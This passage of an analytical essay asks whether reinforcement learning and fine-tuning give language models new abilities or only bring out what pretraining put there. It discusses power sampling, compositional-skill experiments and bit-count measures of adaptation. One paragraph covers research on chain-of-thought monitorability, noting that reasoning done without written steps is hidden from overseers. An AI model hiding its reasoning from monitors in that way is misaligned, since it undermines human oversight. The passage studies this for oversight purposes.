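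The training run that power sampling nearly matched was modest. The trained model's answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, so the run hadn't produced the long chains of thought that reasoning models are known for. Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems, where it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 newer problems it scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding. Across these tests, it also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

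Power sampling might fail on hard problems because it favours the solutions that the base model gives the highest probability, and these are often wrong. If the right solution has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one has 0.3, raising both to the fourth power favours the wrong one by 81 to 1. RLVR can still promote the right solution because the checker identifies it. The reward therefore gives the model information that its own probabilities lack, even if the model never has to produce a new solution.

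### Longer training and more attempts

The main evidence against the pretraining claim comes from longer training. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that RLVR looks limited because most researchers stop it too early. They report that prolonged training uncovers strategies that are "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling".

Training length can't be the whole explanation, since in Yue and colleagues' run the score for 256 attempts fell steadily as training went on. More steps of the same kind would presumably have lowered it further. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from ProRL's longer training also shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stalled or declined.

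NVIDIA's next idea was to increase the number of attempts at each problem during training. This could help GRPO because a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 256 has a 92% chance. Yue and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they increased the number of attempts from 8 to 32. The model's score for 128 attempts improved, but the base model still overtook it.

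When training finds and reinforces a rare solution, it elicits something the base model could already produce. But this can also lead further, because the trained model then explores from a new starting point, and may produce one time in a hundred a solution that the base model would produce one time in a million. This would reconcile the two sets of results fairly well, but it remains a guess until someone tracks individual problems through a long training run.

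Outsiders can't settle the question for the strongest models of 2026, because their developers don't release the base versions. Public experiments mostly use models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies can afford.

### Combining skills

With natural problems, nobody can be sure what the base model's pretraining data covered, so several groups have built artificial tasks in which they control what the model learns before reasoning training.

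Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply functions to strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "cba" and then "ccbbaa". A model can know f and g separately without being able to apply one after the other. They used reinforcement learning on such combinations and found that the model could then handle pairs it had never seen together, as well as chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

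*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, although the pretrained version did occasionally solve these problems.

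Other experiments found much less improvement beyond the base model. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, using separate problems for each skill. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that called for a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

The results in *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain the disagreement. The test problems chained several calculations, each using the result of the one before. If the model had first seen some chains of two calculations in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it had seen none, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could do every calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

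I think the zero-reward problem accounts for most of this pattern. If a model never chains two steps in any of its attempts, it never earns a reward for doing so. To learn this, it needs either a few examples or combined problems easy enough to solve occasionally. Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations, while OMEGA trained on separate skills and used combinations only for testing.

The same holds for more realistic mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. At 4 billion parameters, models trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% for models trained on the single problems. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined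 tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Models learn some new combinations more easily than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 2, 3 and 5 with (3 + 5) × 2. After reinforcement learning, models could handle larger sets of numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they had never seen. They learned shallow, balanced expressions first and still struggled with some deep, lopsided ones. If they had learned a single general skill of combining steps, the expression's shape would presumably have mattered less.

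Whether these results refute the pretraining claim depends on what counts as a capability. If only f and g count, the model had both before reinforcement learning, but if carrying out g after f is a separate capability, reinforcement learning added it. The second reading seems more natural to me, since most of what people call reasoning consists of putting known steps together. Hardly anyone would say that a student who knows the rules of algebra can already prove every theorem that follows from them.

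### Reasoning without written steps

Part of a model's reasoning never appears in its chain of thought. A model that answers without writing out steps must do all its reasoning in its layers, and how much it can do there seems to depend heavily on pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architectural changes also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better reasoning without written steps.

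Both works are mainly about oversight, because people who check on a model by reading its chain of thought learn less if the model can do more without one. The finding supports the pretraining claim fairly well. If post-training supplied most of the ability to reason without a chain of thought, the quality of the base model shouldn't predict that ability so well. But a correlation across models can't rule out that post-training adds something too, and it provides little evidence about long written reasoning, where reinforcement learning has its largest effects.

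Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes training for written reasoning as elicitation. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls early results from 2023 and writes of "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". This is evidence of how a leading developer thinks about the method, but it is not a measurement.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

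Even if RLVR only turns rare successes into frequent ones, it could matter as much in practice as a new ability, because a success at pass@256 is useful only if someone can recognise the one right answer among 256. For code with good unit tests, this is easy and takes only computing time. For proofs that each take an expert ten minutes to check, it would take up to 43 hours. An AI agent often can't try again after it sends an email or deletes a file.

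Reliability also determines which longer tasks a model can complete, because gains at each step multiply, as they did on GSM8K. If a base model gets each of a task's five steps right 10% of the time, even 256 attempts give it only about a 0.3% chance of completing the task once. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. Training elicited the individual steps, since each was easy to find in the base model's samples. But the base model was very unlikely to produce the complete solution in any realistic number of attempts, so by Li and Liu's definition, training created the ability to complete the task.

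## Measuring in bits how much adaptation adds

Whether a skill counts as elicited depends largely on how much help the model needed to show it. But it is hard to compare a 670-word prompt with 817 worked solutions or a long run of reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring help in a common unit, the number of bits in the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to do a task well.

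### Task complexity

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a rule S that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over inputs drawn from p:

$$\text{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[\,S(x,P(x))\,]$$

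The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\,\{\,\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The program has to be self-contained. One that solves 90% of word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it must understand English, plan a solution and calculate. The next step is to let the program read a model's weights θ for free. The shortest program that reaches the target with this help has length C(T_δ | θ), and the saving is the information the model contains about the task:

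$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once the pretrained model is available.

Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either one in general. The length of any working program is an upper bound on the task's complexity, but a shorter program may exist.

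### Data, weights and prompts as programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat small training sets, small changes to the weights and good prompts as three ways to write a program. Each program is a Python script with a file attached.

| Kind of program | What the file holds | What the script does before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Decompresses them and fine-tunes the model on them |
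| Parameter | The weights of an adapter, a small add-on to the frozen model | Attaches the adapter |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Decompresses it and puts it before each question |

The adapters use a method called LoRA, and each adapter weight normally counts as 16 bits. The researchers don't count the length of standard Python libraries, including the ones that run language models.

They compress text with arithmetic coding, which works best when a model predicts the text well. Suppose the model gives "She" a probability of 1/4 as the first word and "has" a probability of 1/2 as the second.

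1. Take the line from 0 to 1 and give each possible first word a slice as wide as its probability. "She" might get the slice from 0.5 to 0.75.
2. Divide that slice among the possible second words in the same way. "has" might get the part from 0.5 to 0.625.
3. Store a number that picks out the final slice. It is 1/8 wide, so three binary digits are enough.

To decompress the text, a program runs the same model, divides the line in the same way and reads off the words. The compressed size in bits is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, which is the loss that supervised fine-tuning lowers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimated file sizes from the loss, without compressing the text. A long solution adds few bits if the model already assigns high probability to most of its words.

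### Results on mathematics, translation and instructions

The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3. The researchers took each model after its first training stage, before any mid-training, so the instruction data that Olmo3's developers added later can't explain the results. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, instruction following with IFEval, and English-to-French translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

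| Pretrained model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

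With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 BLEU on translation. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed training data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

The 545-byte program was probably a prompt, because prompts dominate at that length. The script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt. That is too little space for much mathematics, so the result is strong evidence that Olmo3-32B could already solve most of these problems. Some of the gain may come from learning where to put the answer, as in earlier comparisons with base models.

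The breakdown also shows a limit of the measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the programming language changes a task's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant could easily be a few thousand bits, the length of their shortest programs. At that scale, differences in length between kinds of program partly reflect how wordy the scripts are.

Most of the 6.2-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3 comes from how the program stores its information, so it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The program contains the whole fine-tuned model, whose three billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Those weights came from running a training script on the pretrained model, with a training set that compresses to about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that stored the training set and repeated the training should in principle reach the same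 score at less than a thousandth of the length.

### Random weights and post-trained weights

A short program is evidence about pretraining only if the same methods fail on a model that was never pretrained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore repeated the search on models with random weights. The best program they found for an Olmo3-7B with random weights solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random-weight model probably reached 26.6% because a model can follow some IFEval rules by accident, such as not using commas.

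This control shows that the fine-tuning data could not teach the skills by itself, but it doesn't measure how complex the tasks are without a pretrained model. One of the methods stores a complete set of weights, so a program of that length could contain the successful fine-tuned model without using the randomly initialized one, but training from random weights didn't find such a program.

The researchers also started from the finished assistants. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved these assistants' scores further, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed millions of bits to reach its best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

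There are two problems with crediting post-training for this. The first, which the researchers point out themselves, is that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, and a model already trained for a test needs little further adaptation to do well on it. To separate out this effect, the researchers also plotted curves for translation and for e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but they don't discuss those results.

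The second problem is that SmolLM3 also went through mid-training between the two checkpoints. Mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens used in post-training. Some of the improvement, and perhaps most of it, may come from mid-training.

Post-training moves information from the program into the weights, which the measure doesn't count. The short programs for finished assistants therefore show that post-training was useful, but not that it added little information.

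### Answers to earlier critics

Lambert and Raghavendra et al. objected that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne et al. answer that this is compatible with the hypothesis once someone names a target score. Some tasks may require an arbitrary amount of extra information to get from a good score to a nearly perfect one. In their experiments, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program the size of one photograph, and even the largest programs scored only slightly higher.

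This is a fair reply to anyone who thought stored knowledge implies a quick plateau. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a supporter can always respond to a rising curve by choosing a lower target.

They also respond to the study that retrained only a model's final layer and concluded that mathematical reasoning goes beyond superficial knowledge. When they applied that method to Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best they had found. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if retraining the final layer can extract it.

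That objection is good, but the two studies address different questions. A final layer has more than a hundred million weights, so nobody would choose it to save bits. The earlier study was meant to test whether changing the choice of words is enough, which can't be determined from a program's length.

A third reply concerns BitDelta, a method that compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight. Its developers took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. At one bit per weight, the difference for SmolLM3 would still take up 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed training set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore say that BitDelta's figure understates how superficial fine-tuning is.

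### Style, facts and the meaning of "short"

Zhou and colleagues contrasted knowledge with format. Under the new definition, an adaptation is superficial if the program is short, whichever of the two it adds. The fact that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 would take at most a few hundred bits. A prompt containing it would therefore count as a superficial adaptation, even though the model never saw that fact in pretraining. A publisher's house style, which is a matter of format, could take far more bits.

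The new version is therefore a different hypothesis, and evidence for it may not be evidence for the original, or vice versa. Evidence for the new version supports the pretraining claim when the program is too short to contain the skill, as with the 82-byte prompt, but it neither supports nor weakens the style claim.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also do not say how short a program must be for the hypothesis to hold, because they see no principled way to choose a cutoff. Instead, they report the whole trade-off between program length and score. That is reasonable for a measurement, but it means two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true.

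Their comparison with pretraining is also less informative than it looks. They compare programs of a few megabytes with 32 terabytes of pretraining data for SmolLM3. The 32 terabytes is the uncompressed size, at four bytes per token, while the program sizes are based on text that a trained model has already compressed.

In a summary for general readers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that their result "grounds the intuition that post-training does not add much new information". But each of their programs adapts a model to a single task, and post-training has to produce an assistant that can handle thousands. If the programs for different tasks had nothing in common, a thousand 3-megabyte programs would total 3 gigabytes. They probably share a great deal, but the experiments don't measure how much.

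### Shorter programs than the ones they found

Every length in these results is an upper bound, and some are certainly too high. For example, zipping the models' weights made them about a fifth smaller, but the researchers left out this step because it could add two hours to each run.

They also tried combining two kinds of program. The combined program stored a few training examples along with numbers that controlled how strongly each batch of examples changed each layer. After a lot of experimenting, they couldn't beat their earlier results. They don't know whether this means the bounds are nearly tight or only that this idea doesn't work.

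Other work suggests that much smaller changes can be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, 10,000 weights come to 20 kilobytes.

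The most extreme case comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They changed each weight matrix W in a model according to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here U, Σ and V come from W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many layers can share them. Reinforcement learning on 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers brought it to 83%.

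The gain could be 15 points or fewer than four, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in a table. The gain is clearer on harder tests. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well.

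Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance by writing longer answers. They present this as a guess, and they tested only mathematics. They also started from a model that had been trained as an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had found earlier that such models need very little further information, so the 26 bytes are little evidence of what a base model learns in pretraining.

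The difference between training methods matters more for the upper bounds. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a model absorb every detail of the example solutions, useful or not, while the reward in reinforcement learning marks which attempts worked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained all their adapters on example solutions, and reinforcement learning might well have found shorter adapters.

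### The cost of finding a short program

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which can be large. To arrive at their 26 bytes, Morris and colleagues had a model make four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, which is 90,000 written solutions in a single run. They repeated this with seven learning rates and three random seeds. The measure also leaves out earlier work behind the IFEval programs, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues built the training data from the answers of a larger Olmo3 model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning.

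The problem is older than language models. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of board games and its own practice games to play better than any human. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so a short program could regenerate AlphaZero's weights if it ran for long enough. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the weights therefore contain almost no information. Finzi and colleagues think this measure clearly misses something because it ignores how much computation the program needs.

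Task complexity rests on the same assumption. Superhuman chess is not a complex task by its definition, since a short program can learn it without a pretrained model. The same applies to training a model to reason. A program could hold a reinforcement learning script and a compressed list of problems with their final answers, then train the model for weeks before answering anything. The program would still be short, so the result would count as superficial by this measure even if the training had created new abilities.

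One remedy would be to limit the program's running time as well as its length. Finzi and colleagues do this with their measure, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model contains about a dangerous task before its developer releases the weights. The cost of the search also matters here, because an attacker might have to spend heavily to find a short program that brings out the dangerous ability, but anyone could then copy that program instantly.

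### Counting only what carries over to new examples

No published work seems to have responded directly to the redefinition yet. The closest is separate research on excess description length, a measure Donoway and colleagues developed to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the model to compress the first answer and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice compresses the next one using the updated model. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, without her sending the weights. A data program works similarly.

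Donoway and colleagues then subtract the part of the message that doesn't help with new questions:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓ is the number of bits Alice used to send each answer, and L is the average number needed to send a new answer with the final model. If four answers took 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits, and a new one takes 4 on average, Alice has sent 24 bits and the excess is 24 − 4 × 4 = 8. The other 16 bits describe details the model couldn't have predicted and can't reuse, such as the names in a word problem.

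Task complexity would count all 24 bits, so the length of a data program tends to overstate what the model learned. If the answers were random, the program would grow with every example while the excess stayed near zero.

This measure also partly distinguishes format from capability. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits of the answer, so that learning a format isn't mistaken for learning a capability. But they caution that the measure depends on the training method and can't show whether a model understands a task or has found a statistical shortcut. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

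*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes takes only a few bits from a single example.

The best evidence that the number of bits depends on what a model can already do comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe briefly. Researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with symbols, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. That amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The drop is good evidence because the researchers had taught the model the related skill themselves, so they knew what it had learned beforehand.
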